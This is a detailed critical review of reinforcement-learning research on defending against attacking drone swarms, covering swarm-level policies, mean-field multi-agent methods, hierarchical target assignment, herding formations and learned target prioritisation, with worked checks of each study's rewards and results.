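In the first test, 100 defenders start bunched together, and 50 attackers approach from the right on a wider front. The policy, trained only for speed, accelerates the swarm, raises its variance to widen it, then splits it into three groups and sends each to one of the attacking swarm's centres. No attackers are left after the fourth step. In the next test, 50 defenders face 50 attackers in two compact waves. The policy is again rewarded for speed and again forms three groups. One meets the front wave while the other two, which are faster, go on to the rear wave. The attack is over after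 the fifth step.

Demir and Ure then repeated the two-wave attack with the bonus for outnumbering. This time the defending swarm stayed together and overwhelmed the front wave before turning to the rear wave. It also finished after the fifth step.

The reward changed the tactics but not the result or the time taken. In the simulation as described, one defender within range is enough to eliminate an attacker, so outnumbering attackers brings no advantage except the bonus itself. In a real engagement, where interceptors miss, sending two at one target could be well worth it. The policy could not learn this from the simulation alone, so the designers had to write it into the reward.

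A trained TD3 policy always gives the same action in the same state, and the two-wave tests start under the same conditions, so one network could not have split the swarm in one test and massed it in the other. Either Demir and Ure trained separate networks, or they used the same network at different stages of its curriculum, but they do not say which. They conclude that the framework adapts to the most common kinds of swarm attack. That may be true of the training method, but the tests do not show it for any single trained policy.

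Three cleared attacks are weak evidence, because Demir and Ure give no success rate over many runs and no baseline. With 100 defenders against 50 attackers, a rule that sends every drone at its nearest attacker might have done as well. Allen's game-theoretic tactics, which involve no learning, show how much a baseline can matter. Against attackers that can evade, they intercepted the whole swarm in an estimated 96.8% of simulated attacks, but ordinary optimisation, tested in the same way, managed 94.6%. The game theory therefore cut the failure rate by about 41%.

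It is also unclear what a win means in Demir and Ure's simulation. Neither reward includes an asset to protect, so catching an attacker far out counts the same as catching it over the power station. They do not report how many defenders survive or whether an interception uses up the defender, which matters a great deal in a fight of 50 against 50.

The flight model is also rough. The simulated world is flat, and drones fly at 30 to 300 metres per second, with the top speed close to that of sound. Turning at the permitted 36 degrees a second at that speed would put about 19 g on the airframe. Demir and Ure note that a more faithful model could replace theirs, but a policy that had learned to rely on such turns would probably need retraining.

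The main limitation of the result is the attackers' simple behaviour. The policy is not given their movement rule, but they cross the map from right to left in every test and do not try to outwit the defence. The paper calls for tests against an intelligent enemy and suggests training two policies against each other.

### A grid and a table of capture times

The grid design is the older of the two, since Demir and Ure cite it as their previous study. It appears in Demir, Satir and colleagues (2022), *Scalable Planning and Learning Framework Development for Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problems*, which the group presented at an American aerospace conference in January 2023. It is closer to Uzun and Üre's work. The state is the share of each swarm in every cell, and a matrix multiplication moves the defending swarm's density forward by one step, but here a network trained with TD3 outputs a new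 matrix at every step.

A full matrix would be too big, with 25 × 25 = 625 entries on a 5 × 5 grid and N⁴ on an N × N grid. Demir and colleagues let a drone only stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, including diagonally. That leaves four options in a corner, six on an edge and nine inside. The 5 × 5 grid has 4 corner, 12 edge and 9 inner cells, so the policy outputs 16 + 72 + 81 = 169 numbers.

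In general the count is (3N − 2)², which grows with N but much more slowly than N⁴. A 20 × 20 grid needs 3,364 numbers, 160 times as many as the cluster design, but it records what share of the swarm is in each place, which the cluster design loses when it drops its weights. The grid still doesn't record how many drones there are, because Demir and colleagues normalise the densities so that each starts at 1.

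Their main idea is to let small fights inform the large plan. They simulated one, three or five pursuers chasing a single evader at equal speed, 50 times for each case, with two methods of pursuit. In straight pursuit, each pursuer flies directly at the evader, which heads for a fixed point. In the area method, the pursuers try to shrink the region that the evader can reach before any of them, and the evader moves to preserve it. The average capture times, in seconds, were these:

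| Pursuers | Straight pursuit | Area method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.22 |

Demir and colleagues conclude that more pursuers capture the evader faster. With straight pursuit, five pursuers take 41% less time than one. With the area method, the reduction is under 3%, which could be chance over 50 runs. The evader's tactics in the area method also differ between the single-pursuer case and the others, so the number of pursuers is not the only thing that changes. The reward uses the straight-pursuit times, which come from an evader that does not try to escape.

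The small games affect the large simulation only through the reward and are never played inside it. The reward is the normalised capture time multiplied by one coefficient, minus the share of attackers still present multiplied by another. As printed, the plus sign on capture time rewards slow captures. Either the normalisation reverses the scale, the formula contains a misprint, or the policy learned to capture slowly.

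The published runs allow a partial check. On a 3 × 3 grid, 100 defenders start at the left and 50 attackers come from the right. Demir and colleagues print the density in every cell at every step, and the totals fit one-for-one losses. If the attackers fly straight to the left, a reader can reconstruct the clashes:

| | Reward for clearing attackers only | Capture time added |
|---|---|---|
| First clash, defenders against attackers | 50 against 25 in each of two cells | About 25 against 25 in one cell, 8 against 25 in another |
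| Second clash | None | About 18 against 18 |
| Last attacker eliminated | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Defenders left | 50 | 50 |

Demir and colleagues describe the new tactic as destroying the attackers in sequence to limit how many the defenders face at once. The reconstruction suggests that the policy gave up a two-to-one advantage, met the attackers at even odds or worse, and took a step longer. A reward for slow captures would teach this, since a lone pursuer takes the longest, but one episode of each kind is too few to be sure. The losses were the same either way, as they must be under a one-for-one rule whenever the defence eliminates every attacker, so the simulation could not have shown a benefit from better odds.

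The same method also defeated attacks on a 5 × 5 grid. The captions give 100 attackers against 100 defenders, but the printed densities again fit 50 attackers. About half of the defenders remain when the last attacker disappears, whereas one-for-one losses between equal swarms would have left none. The fight on the larger map was therefore probably not harder.

Later work has gone further in building large plans from small fights, without reinforcement learning. In *Building Large-Scale Drone Defenses from Small-Team Strategies*, Douglas, Franklin and colleagues (2026) simulate teams of up to eight defenders against up to five attackers. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates over many generations, chooses a scripted behaviour for each defender. The researchers then store how often each team size keeps every attacker from the target.

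The best teams of three stopped three attackers in 95% of runs, and the best teams of four stopped four in 88%. The planner can split ten attackers into groups of three, three and four. If the fights were independent, ten defenders would win all three about 79% of the time. An eleventh defender raises that to about 88% if it joins the group facing four, and to about 84% if it joins a group facing three. Teams that do well alone may do worse side by side, so Douglas and colleagues test the whole defence together and feed the results back. They have run it with up to 45 defenders against 30 attackers, which fly scripted paths that weave and are randomised. Their table stores how often a team wins, which matters more to a defender than how long a capture takes.

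### Later policies that face an opposing swarm

Both Istanbul papers assume, without testing it, that one policy for the whole swarm will learn better than many separate ones. Cui and colleagues tested this, but without an opponent. They trained a single policy on a swarm of 300, giving it a 36-cell histogram of the drones' positions, and compared it with multi-agent learning in which all drones share a network. Multi-agent learning did slightly better at gathering the drones at one point. The single policy did better at the harder tasks of forming two clusters and serving jobs that appear at random places, and multi-agent learning became unstable as the swarm grew. They acknowledge that multi-agent learning might have done better with other settings.

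The best evidence for swarms facing an opponent comes from *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025), which builds on the theory by Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras of games between two large teams. All drones on a team run the same network, which takes the drone's own cell and the densities of both swarms as input. The critic receives only the densities, so its size does not depend on the number of drones. Unlike in the Istanbul simulations, both sides are trained.

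In their battlefield game, attackers try to reach target cells on a grid while defenders block them. A drone's risk of elimination in a cell rises with the other side's numerical advantage there, so massing helps. With 100 drones a side, they tested their method and four others against each other in every pairing and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The score measures how well the attackers occupy the targets, so a lower score means a better defence. Against the strongest attackers, their defence held the score to 76, while the other four allowed between 83 and 86. Against a weaker attacker, it held the score to 36, while the others allowed between 52 and 65. The learned defence is clearly better than the alternatives, but a good attacker still does well against it.

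One of the losing methods resembles the Istanbul grid design. It uses DDPG, TD3's predecessor, and a single learner outputs the movement rule for an entire team. As an attacker, it scored zero against every defence. In a simple test game with a known solution, it took 61 hours to train, compared with just over two for the new method, and still did not find the solution. Jeloka and colleagues could not stabilise it despite extensive tuning. The failure may not carry over to the Istanbul design, because TD3 fixes some of DDPG's faults and the Istanbul grids were tiny. But it suggests that a shared network queried by each drone is easier to train than one that outputs a whole matrix at once.

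Jeloka and colleagues also tested a version of the battlefield game in which each drone sees only nearby cells, rather than the full map, and exchanges estimates of the enemy's density with its neighbours. Training penalises networks whose output changes sharply when the density estimate shifts slightly. Noisy messages changed the outcome by no more than 5%. On a larger 8 × 8 grid, attackers feinted towards one target before turning to the other, and defenders split up to cover both. Jeloka and colleagues did not run competing methods on this grid because of the computation required, so those runs are only illustrations.

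Wang, Sun and colleagues, whose herding policy needed the attackers' velocity, follow Demir and Ure in steering the whole defending swarm with a few numbers, but use numbers that describe a shape. Five numbers set the formation's position, its orientation, the spacing between drones and the size of its opening. The policy receives 12 inputs and adjusts these five numbers as the attack develops, closing an open arc into a ring. The defenders then move the trapped attackers to a safe area. The attackers are 25% faster than the defenders and are scripted to head for the protected area, avoid defenders and keep apart from one another. The script's settings vary from run to run, and the policy does not receive them.

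Their rewards raise the same question as Demir and Ure's. One version always scores the defenders on surrounding the attackers, keeping them away, staying between them and the protected area, and facing them. When the defenders started on the wrong side of the protected area, this version succeeded in under 60% of training runs. The formation kept turning to face the attackers and never closed around them. Dropping every term except the surrounding one once the ring was more than half closed fixed this.

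The tests are much more extensive than those of 2022. Three competing methods, which control drones individually, did well against slow attackers but failed against fast ones, even though they received exact positions and the learned policy received noisy ones. The learned policy was trained with 8 defenders against 3 attackers. It was then tested in 100 runs at each of four larger sizes, up to 50 defenders against 20 attackers, and succeeded in 97% to 99% of runs at each size. Seven ground robots also herded three others in a laboratory.

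When drones could communicate with neighbours up to 6 metres away, the success rate fell from 99% to 61% as the share of lost messages rose from 20% to 80%. With a 4-metre range, the same increase in lost messages reduced it from 73% to 43%.

The method also assumes that no attacker can slip between two defenders less than 3 metres apart. When Wang, Sun and colleagues halved the true blocking distance without giving the policy the new value, success dropped from 100% to 44%. Placing the same defenders closer together lowered it further, to 3%, because the ring became too small, while adding two defenders brought it back to 85%. Herding also depends on attackers trying to avoid the defenders. An attacker willing to sacrifice a few drones to break through the ring would violate that condition, and none of their attack patterns includes one.

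## Simulations in which many drones learn to defend together

A policy that steers a whole swarm with a few numbers cannot send a particular drone after a particular attacker. Researchers who want that kind of control give each drone its own policy and train all the drones in the same simulation. This makes training harder, because each drone's behaviour keeps changing while the others are learning how to respond to it.

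### Why drones that learn together disturb each other

Suppose two defenders face two attackers, one on the left and one on the right, and each defender must choose a side without knowing the other's choice. Both receive a reward of 1 if they cover both attackers and 0 otherwise. At first, each goes left 80% of the time. Going right therefore succeeds 80% of the time and going left only 20%, so both learn to go right. They then leave the left attacker uncovered, and what they learned before the switch is misleading. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. A Markov decision process has a fixed transition rule, but the rule each drone faces changes whenever the other drones change their behaviour.

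Shared rewards also make it hard for a defender to tell whether a change in its own behaviour helped. Suppose twenty defenders are all rewarded for the total number of attackers stopped, and each stops its own attacker two times in three. If one defender improves and stops an attacker it would have missed, the total rises by 1, but luck among the other nineteen typically moves the total by about 2 in either direction.

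The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, each learner can use information about all the drones, which in a contest can include the opponents' states and actions, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains. In flight, each drone acts only on its own observations. A widely used algorithm of this kind is MADDPG, the multi-agent version of DDPG. Each drone has an actor that takes in only that drone's observation, and a critic that estimates

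Q_i(o₁, …, o_N, a₁, …, a_N)

from the observations o and actions a of all N drones. In the example, a critic that knows only that its own drone went right and failed cannot explain the failure, while a critic that knows both went right can. It can also hold the other drones' actions fixed and ask what a change by its own drone would be worth, which helps with credit. After training the critics are no longer needed, and only the actors fly.

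The weakness is that the critic's input grows quickly with the number of drones. Simonjan, Harshina and Schranz (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Countermeasures against Attacking UAV Swarms*, trained both defenders and attackers with MADDPG and stopped at seven drones in total because training became too slow beyond that. Each drone observes its distance to every other drone, so doubling the number of drones doubles the number of observations and nearly doubles the length of each, which roughly quadruples the critic's input.

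### Replacing the neighbours with their average

Mean-field methods shrink the critic's input by replacing the list of the other drones' actions with one average:

Q_i(s_i, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Q_i(s_i, a_i, ā_i)

Here s_i is drone i's state and ā_i is the average action of its neighbours. In the simulations of Wang, Yu and colleagues, who study the defence of a dome-shaped boundary, each defender in a team of fifty observes 159 numbers: nine about itself, three about each of the 49 others and three about its target. A MADDPG critic would take in all fifty observations and actions, about 8,000 numbers, whereas a mean-field critic needs about 170.

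The average loses information that can matter. If one neighbour swerves left and another swerves right by the same amount, their average is the same as that of two neighbours flying straight, but the collision risk is different.

Averaging also requires comparable actions. These simulations have 16 types of drone, which differ in how they steer, how fast they fly and how the wind affects them. The same pair of numbers is a turning rate for one type and a direction of flight for another, so averaging actions across types is meaningless. An earlier method, multi-type mean-field learning, averages within each type, but with twenty drones of 16 types there is little more than one drone per type to average.

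### A race to the edge of the dome

Before training anything, Wang, Yu and colleagues solve the game for one attacker and one defender. The attacker starts outside the dome and wants to reach any point B on it. The defender starts inside and wants to be there first. They set the defender's speed to 1 and the attacker's to v, which is at most 1, so the defender's delay relative to the attacker is

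P(B) = |DB| − |AB| / v

where |DB| and |AB| are the distances from defender and attacker to B. If P is positive the attacker wins. The attacker's best choice is the point B* where P is largest, and both sides' best path is a straight line to B* at full speed. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

The attacker should not always take the shortest path to the dome. Suppose the dome has a radius of 1 km, the attacker is 2 km north of its centre and flies at 80 metres per second, and the defender is 600 metres east of the centre and flies at 100. The attacker needs 12.5 seconds to reach the nearest point of the dome, due north of the centre, and the defender needs 11.7, so the attacker arrives 0.8 seconds after the defender. At a point 11 degrees further west, the attacker arrives only 0.3 seconds after the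 defender. An attacker flying at 85 metres per second would still reach the nearest point after the defender, but would reach the other point 0.4 seconds before the defender.

The best point does not move while the attacker and defender both fly towards it, so neither gains by changing course. For any position of the defender, a closed surface around the dome separates the attacker's winning starting positions from its losing ones.

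The solution assumes that the defender can see which point the attacker has chosen, so it does not cover feints. The simulations that check the solution give the attacker a speed of 1.0 and the defender 0.8, although the theorem assumes a defender at least as fast as the attacker. The results agree with the formula, but unless the printed speeds are swapped, the theorem does not cover the case simulated.

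### Embedded mean-field actor-critic

For larger fights, Wang, Yu and colleagues first pair defenders with attackers using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall matching between two lists. Each attacker then flies at full speed to its best point on the dome. The defenders must learn to reach their attackers despite wind, noise and different steering, without hitting one another. A defender earns 10 points for intercepting its attacker and 10 for each unit of distance it closes. It loses 0.01 at every step and 0.03 for each other defender that is too close.

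This reward largely avoids the problem of shared credit, since each defender is responsible for its own target. But it gives no credit for stopping an attacker that another defender has missed, and the learned policy does not decide which defender pursues which attacker. The defenders are left to learn mostly collision avoidance together, and Wang, Yu and colleagues say the influence of neighbours shows up mainly there.

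Embedded mean-field actor-critic (EMFAC) adds two parts to the mean-field critic. One is an encoder, a network that turns every drone's command into the same kind of code, four numbers long in the main experiments. During training, another network predicts a drone's next state from its current state and the average of its neighbours' codes. Accurate predictions require the codes to keep whatever matters about the neighbours' actions. In a test with two types of drone, the encoded actions were much less spread out than the raw ones. This is weaker evidence for the encoder than it seems, because multiplying every action by a small number would also reduce the spread.

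The other part is attention, which gives each neighbour a weight. A network trained to predict the reward computes the weights from the drone's state. In the main setting, the method keeps the highest 30% of the weights, or six drones out of twenty, and applies them to both the state and the averaged actions. In a fight of five against five, Wang, Yu and colleagues found that the highest weights belonged to drones that were close by or heading in a similar direction. Only the critic uses the encoder and the weights, so neither slows the drones down in flight.

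EMFAC was tested against eight other methods with 10, 20, 30 and 50 drones a side. One is a fixed rule that sends each drone straight to the interception point and ignores the wind. IDDPG and ITD3 train each drone as if it were alone, MADDPG and MATD3 use centralised critics, and HADDPG and HATD3 update different kinds of drones in turn. MTMFAC uses multi-type mean-field learning. Over five random seeds, EMFAC had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions at every team size, although all the methods got worse as the number of drones increased.

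With twenty a side, they also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Success rate (%) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full EMFAC | 65.8 ± 6.7 | 2.2 ± 1.2 |
| No attention on the averaged actions | 62.5 ± 9.9 | 2.2 ± 1.1 |
| No encoder, attention kept | 57.8 ± 12.3 | 2.7 ± 1.4 |
| No attention on the state | 45.1 ± 4.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| No attention at all | 42.9 ± 6.7 | 3.1 ± 1.8 |
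| MTMFAC | 42.1 ± 8.4 | 3.2 ± 1.4 |

Most of the gain comes from attention on the state, which focuses the critic on a few drones. The encoder that gives the method its name adds less than one point without attention and eight points with it, but the variation between seeds is too large to be confident of the eight-point gain. If the success rate counts single interceptions, as the description suggests, about seven of twenty attackers still reach the dome, even though none of them dodges.

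The flight test used two defenders and two attackers, all Crazyflies (palm-sized quadcopters), in an area of 2 by 2 metres. A motion-capture system supplied their positions. EMFAC succeeded 98.8% of the time, ITD3 98.7%, MTMFAC 98.0%, IDDPG 93.2% and MATD3 87.4%. The differences between the first three are far smaller than their variation, and IDDPG had fewer collisions than EMFAC. The test showed that the networks can fly real drones, but it could not have shown an advantage for mean-field averaging, because each defender had only one neighbour to average.

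### A command layer above the flying

Wang, Yu and colleagues use a fixed algorithm to match defenders to attackers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, trained a network for that decision too. In their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty*, an upper layer picks targets from a list and a lower layer controls the flight. They split the decisions because choosing one of ten attackers is a discrete choice, while choosing a speed and direction is continuous, and a single network trained to do both learns badly.

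The upper layer assigns one defender at a time. Its reward estimates the chance that a defender catches an attacker as

q = ρ / (ρ + d)

where ρ is the defender's capture radius and d the distance between them. When several defenders go after the same attacker, their chances combine as 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…, and the result is multiplied by the attacker's top speed, so that fast attackers count for more.

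For example, a defender with a capture radius of 1 metre that is 4 metres from an attacker has q = 0.2. If the attacker's top speed is 0.8, assigning this defender is worth 0.16. Adding a second identical defender raises the combined chance of capture to 0.36 but adds only 0.13 to the value. Sending it to another attacker at the same distance with a top speed of 0.7 adds 0.14, so the upper layer earns more by assigning the defenders to different attackers. The formula has the same form as the one for weapon-target assignment, but the chances of capture come from the designers' formula and not from measured captures.

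Wu and colleagues train the lower layer with MADDPG. Each defender observes 16 numbers describing itself, its target, its nearest neighbour and the nearest obstacle. This short observation probably explains why MADDPG worked here with twenty defenders, while Simonjan and colleagues stopped at seven drones. If each drone observes only its nearest neighbour, the critic's input grows in proportion to the number of drones rather than to the square of that number.

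The upper layer also has to decide when to reassign targets. Wu and colleagues trained a set of networks to predict the outcome of an assignment, and the upper layer reassigns sooner when the predictions are uncertain. It reassigned most often in the middle of the fight, when the two swarms met. Fixed intervals of 13, 16 or 19 steps gave worse results, and the gap grew with the size of the swarms. Wu and colleagues also trained each layer alone before training both together. Skipping this step slowed learning but did not change the final performance.

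In the simulations, defenders fly at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the attackers' top speeds range from 0.6 to 1. A scripted rule draws the attackers to their target and pushes them away from defenders and obstacles. Each defender can capture only one attacker. The table gives the share of 100 simulated fights that the defenders won. The networks in the last column were trained with twenty drones on each side.

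| Method | 10 a side | 15 a side | 20 a side | 35 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer learning | 94% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Heuristic modelled on biological networks | 85% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| Expert rules | 86% | 79% | 72% | 62% |
| Game theory | 69% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| One network for everything | 77% | 70% | 69% | 65% |

The two-layer method clearly outperformed a single network. It led the heuristic by only seven to nine points in this table, and the lead in any one column could be luck, but it was ahead at every size tested, with four obstacles and with eight. It was also much faster than the heuristic. With 35 drones on each side, the defenders' decisions took 4 seconds in total, compared with 89.

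Defenders win if they capture more than half of the attackers. With ten a side, six captures count as a win even if the other four attackers reach the site they are attacking, so a 94% win rate is a much weaker result than stopping 94% of attackers. Wu and colleagues do not compare their upper layer with an ordinary assignment algorithm using the same learned flight control, so it is unclear whether learning to assign targets helps or whether the benefit comes only from separating assignment from flying. In a trial with three real robots on each side, the defenders caught every attacker.

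### Blocking and misleading attackers

All the defenders described so far win by catching attackers. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that projectiles, collisions and electromagnetic weapons can make drones crash out of control and scatter debris, and that jamming and false navigation signals do not work against drones that fly autonomously. Cities therefore need another kind of defence, and some researchers try to keep attackers away without touching them.

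Simonjan and colleagues trained drones for two defences. In the shield, defenders earn rewards for staying near the target and keeping attackers far from it. Attackers lose points for coming too close to any other drone, so defenders obstruct them. In the message defence, defenders pose as members of the attacking swarm and broadcast the position of a false target.

Defenders using the shield won about 60% to 90% of the smallest fights, and the shield clearly worked better than the false messages. It worked poorly once attackers outnumbered defenders, because the attackers were also learning and began to split up and come from all sides. Their learning may also explain why the messages did worse, since attackers that are punished for following false messages have a reason to ignore them. Simonjan and colleagues consider the shield more realistic because it does not need access to the attackers'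 radio channel. The only baseline was a group of defenders that moved at random, so it is hard to tell how much better the trained defenders were than drones that were simply in the way.

### Herding with a closed formation

Herding goes further than blocking, as defenders surround the attackers and move them to a place where they can do no harm. *Multi-Swarm Herding* (Chipade and Panagou, 2020) describes a herding method that uses no reinforcement learning. The defenders are connected by strings that attackers cannot pass, for instance ropes on spring-loaded pulleys, and together they form a closed net called a StringNet.

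The defenders first gather in a straight line across the attackers' expected path and connect their strings. They then approach the attackers in that line, close around them, and move the closed ring to the nearest safe area. They close in two steps, forming a half circle and then a full circle. If they went straight to a full circle, the defenders at the two ends would immediately head for each other, and the barrier in front of the attackers would shrink too early.

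The size of the ring depends on the number of defenders. With N defenders and a longest string of length R, the largest circle that fits inside the ring has radius

(R / 2) · cot(π / N)

Eight defenders with 3-metre strings can enclose a circle of radius 3.6 metres, and eighteen can enclose one of 8.5 metres. If the attackers spread out further, one ring cannot hold them.

Chipade and Panagou deal with this by splitting the defence. When the attackers are too spread out, a clustering algorithm groups nearby attackers that are moving alike. An optimiser then assigns each group as many defenders as it has attackers, choosing only defenders that are already next to each other on the net. The exact solution takes too long with more than about 100 drones, so they also use a faster method that repeatedly divides the problem into a left and a right half and produces assignments that are almost as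 good. In a simulation of 18 defenders against 18 attackers, the attackers split into groups of 13 and 5, and the larger group then split again. The defenders formed three rings and took all the attackers to safe areas.

That was a single successful run, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The method assumes that defenders are faster than attackers and at least as numerous, that attackers steer away from defenders, and that every group has at least three attackers. Chipade and Panagou leave lone attackers to future work. This gap is serious because a ring takes at least three defenders, so if all 18 attackers flew alone, 18 defenders could enclose only six of them.

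### Learning the shape of the formation

Wang, Sun and colleagues drop the assumption that defenders are faster. Their policy adjusts five numbers that describe a formation. They divide herding into a defending phase, which ends when the ring of defenders closes, and a guiding phase, in which the ring moves to the safe area. They use learning only in the defending phase. In the guiding phase, the ring keeps its size and shape, and an ordinary obstacle-avoidance method steers it.

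The three competing methods that failed against faster attackers did so because the defenders moved in before they had surrounded the attackers, which could then fly around them. One method divides the area between defenders according to which drone can reach each point first. Another has defenders circle the attackers to shrink the space the attackers can reach, and the third predicts the attackers' movements and forms a polygon around each one. In the learned formation, the defenders wait in an open arc. The attackers fly into it because they are heading for the protected area, and the defenders then close it behind them.

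Each defender keeps its own estimate of the five numbers and adjusts it in two ways at once:

dθ_i/dt = π(s_i) + c · Σ (θ_j − θ_i)

The term π(s_i) is the policy's adjustment. The sum runs over the defender's neighbours j and pulls its estimate θ_i towards theirs. If one defender's estimate of the spacing is 2 metres and its neighbours' estimates are 2.4, the sum raises its estimate. When Wang, Sun and colleagues removed the sum, the estimates drifted apart, the ring deformed and attackers escaped through the gaps. They also prove that all the estimates converge on the best values, but the proof assumes that the policy never pushes an estimate away from those values. Good training should produce such a policy but is not guaranteed to.

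A policy trained with eight defenders can command fifty if its input and output are rescaled. The program multiplies the attackers' radius by 8/50 before passing it to the policy, so that the input matches a fight of the size used in training. It multiplies the resulting spacing by the same factor, so that the fifty defenders form an arc of the intended length, and lengthens the arc if the attacking swarm is larger than those in training. In some of the few failures at the larger sizes, the outermost attacker stayed just outside a ring that the program counted as closed. Spacing the defenders 10% farther apart can fix this.

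Wang, Sun and colleagues also tried attacks unlike those in training. The formation contained a V-shaped swarm. When two swarms came from different directions, the program divided the defenders into two groups before the policy took over. When a second swarm appeared after the first was surrounded, the formation opened to a preset angle, carried the first swarm towards the second and closed around both. Each test was a single demonstration, and the most difficult decisions in the last two followed fixed rules.

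The weakest point is the barrier. Chipade and Panagou's strings would physically stop a drone, but these defenders rely on a rule that attackers cannot pass between two defenders less than 3 metres apart. Simulated attackers also steer away from the nearest point of the whole formation, not just the nearest defender, so the barrier depends partly on how the attackers are programmed. With a 3-metre limit, the StringNet formula gives eight defenders a maximum enclosed radius of 3.6 metres, barely more than the 3.5 metres used as the attacking swarm's reference size in training. With a 1.5-metre limit, the maximum is only 1.8 metres. This is why halving the distance reduced success so much and why extra defenders helped. With four more defenders, at least 97% of runs succeeded at every distance tested.

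The ground robots used to test the method were slower than the simulated drones, at 0.15 metres per second for defenders and 0.2 for attackers. Six defenders closed around two attackers after 23 seconds, and seven closed around three after about 30. Both groups reached the safe area in under 70 seconds. The attackers ran the same kind of script as in the simulation, so these trials tested the robots' control but not the barrier.

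### What the defenders know, and how fast they are

The studies make very different assumptions, so their success rates cannot be compared directly:

| Study | What defenders know about attackers | Sizes tested, defenders against attackers | Faster side | Attackers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | Position of their own target | 10 v 10 to 50 v 50 | Defenders, in the theory | Fly straight to the boundary |
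| Wu and colleagues | Position and speed of their own target | 10 v 10 to 35 v 35 | Attackers, by 20% to 100% | Scripted, avoid defenders |
| Simonjan and colleagues | Positions of all attackers | 2 v 2 to 4 v 3 | Both have the same five moves | Learned, avoid all drones |
| Chipade and Panagou | Positions and speeds within a sensing zone | 18 v 18 | Defenders | Avoid defenders, split up |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Noisy positions and speeds | 8 v 3 to 50 v 20 | Attackers, by 25% | Scripted, avoid defenders |

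Execution is only partly decentralised in most of these studies, because each drone flies by its own policy but is assumed to know where its target is. Wang, Sun and colleagues use a central station that tracks every attacker and broadcasts the data. If the enemy destroyed the station or cut its radio link, the defenders would lose their targets, even though their policies still worked. The target assignment of Wang, Yu and colleagues and the upper layer of Wu and colleagues both need a view of the whole fight. Execution is more decentralised in Chang's (2025) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Learning Cooperative and Scalable Behavior for Decentralized Drone Swarms in Adversarial Environments*, where each drone has only its own observations and messages from drones within a limited range.

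Speed and numbers partly make up for each other. Faster attackers beat methods that chase them individually, but a large enough group of slower defenders can still surround them. The largest herding test used five defenders for every two attackers. Assuming equal numbers favours the defenders when the attacking drones are cheap, and the one study in which attackers outnumbered defenders found that the defenders' shield became much weaker.

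Herding and shields work only against attackers that avoid defenders. But an attacker that ignored defenders would be easier to intercept because its path would be predictable, as in the race to the dome. A defence that could switch from herding to interception when attackers stop avoiding it would be harder to exploit than either tactic alone, but none of these five studies trains one.

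## Learned prioritisation of targets and comparison with planners that do not learn

Choosing which attacker to stop next is a separate task from flying, and planners that do not learn already do it well. A learned method therefore has to outperform these planners, not just a simple rule. Palmas is a clear test case because the network in that work only chooses targets.

### Fifty drones against four effectors

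In the simulation, 50 drones appear along one edge of a square arena 200 metres wide and fly towards the opposite half, which contains three circular ground zones worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four effectors stand in a row in front of the zones. Each can swing horizontally at 90 degrees a second, fires only once it is pointing at its target, and then needs half a second to recharge. The chance of a hit falls as the drone gets farther from the line of aim.

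A bad choice of target wastes time. An effector needs two seconds to turn 180 degrees, and the fastest drones cover 60 metres in that time.

Each round of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses 16,384 decisions, 512 from each of the 32 parallel simulations. The advantage of a decision is its result minus the value network's prediction. Rewards are on a scale where −1 is the worst damage that the attack could do. If the network predicted −0.40 from some moment onwards and the result was −0.35, the advantage is roughly +0.05. PPO then changes the policy so as to increase the average of

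min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here A is the advantage, and r is the decision's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the old policy made a good decision 20% of the time and ε is 0.15. The score then improves as that probability rises to 23%, but no further. The program goes through the same 16,384 decisions ten times, and without this limit the policy could drift far from the one that produced them. Palmas lowers ε from 0.15 to 0.025 over the course of training, so the changes become smaller.

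The action mask sets the probability of choosing a downed drone to zero and rescales the other probabilities. If 10 of the 50 drones are still flying and an untrained policy picks targets at random without a mask, all four effectors aim at live drones in only one of every 625 steps on average. This helps explain why the masked version learned so much faster, and Palmas used it for all the later comparisons.

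Over 500 simulated attacks, the hand-written rule let through an average of 52.14% of the possible damage and the learned policy 40.70%, a reduction of 22%. The learned policy also kept its effectors on target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rule, and used the weapons more. These two measures correlate only weakly with damage, so the damage figures are a better basis for comparison.

### The rule that the network beat

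Palmas names three kinds of rule common in real systems: nearest drone first, nearness weighted by zone value, and smallest expected loss. The tests include only one hand-written rule.

The rule gives each drone a score. It divides the drone's distance to each of the three zones by the product of that zone's value and radius, adds the results, and divides the total by the drone's explosive power. The drone with the lowest score has the highest priority.

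As printed, this formula puts too much weight on distance from the least valuable zone. Value times radius is 20 for the zone worth 2 points, 150 for the zone worth 5 and 200 for the zone worth 10, so a metre of distance from the least valuable zone adds ten times as much to the score as a metre from the most valuable one. For example, of two drones with equal explosive power, one is about to hit the centre of the zone worth 10 and scores 2.95. The other is flying low, 30 metres from the centre of the zone worth 2, and scores 2.56, so the rule puts it first. Palmas describes the impact points as evenly spread over the target area. If so, the zone worth 2 accounts for only about 2% of the damage the attack could do.

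The formula also has no term for the effector, such as where it is pointing or how long it would take to turn, so it ranks the drones identically for all four effectors. All four therefore aim at the same drone unless another rule assigns them different targets, and the paper describes no such rule. If each shot has a 50% chance of hitting, four shots at one drone bring down 0.94 drones on average, while one shot at each of four drones brings down two. Palmas has released the code, which would show whether the program has such a rule and whether it uses the formula as printed.

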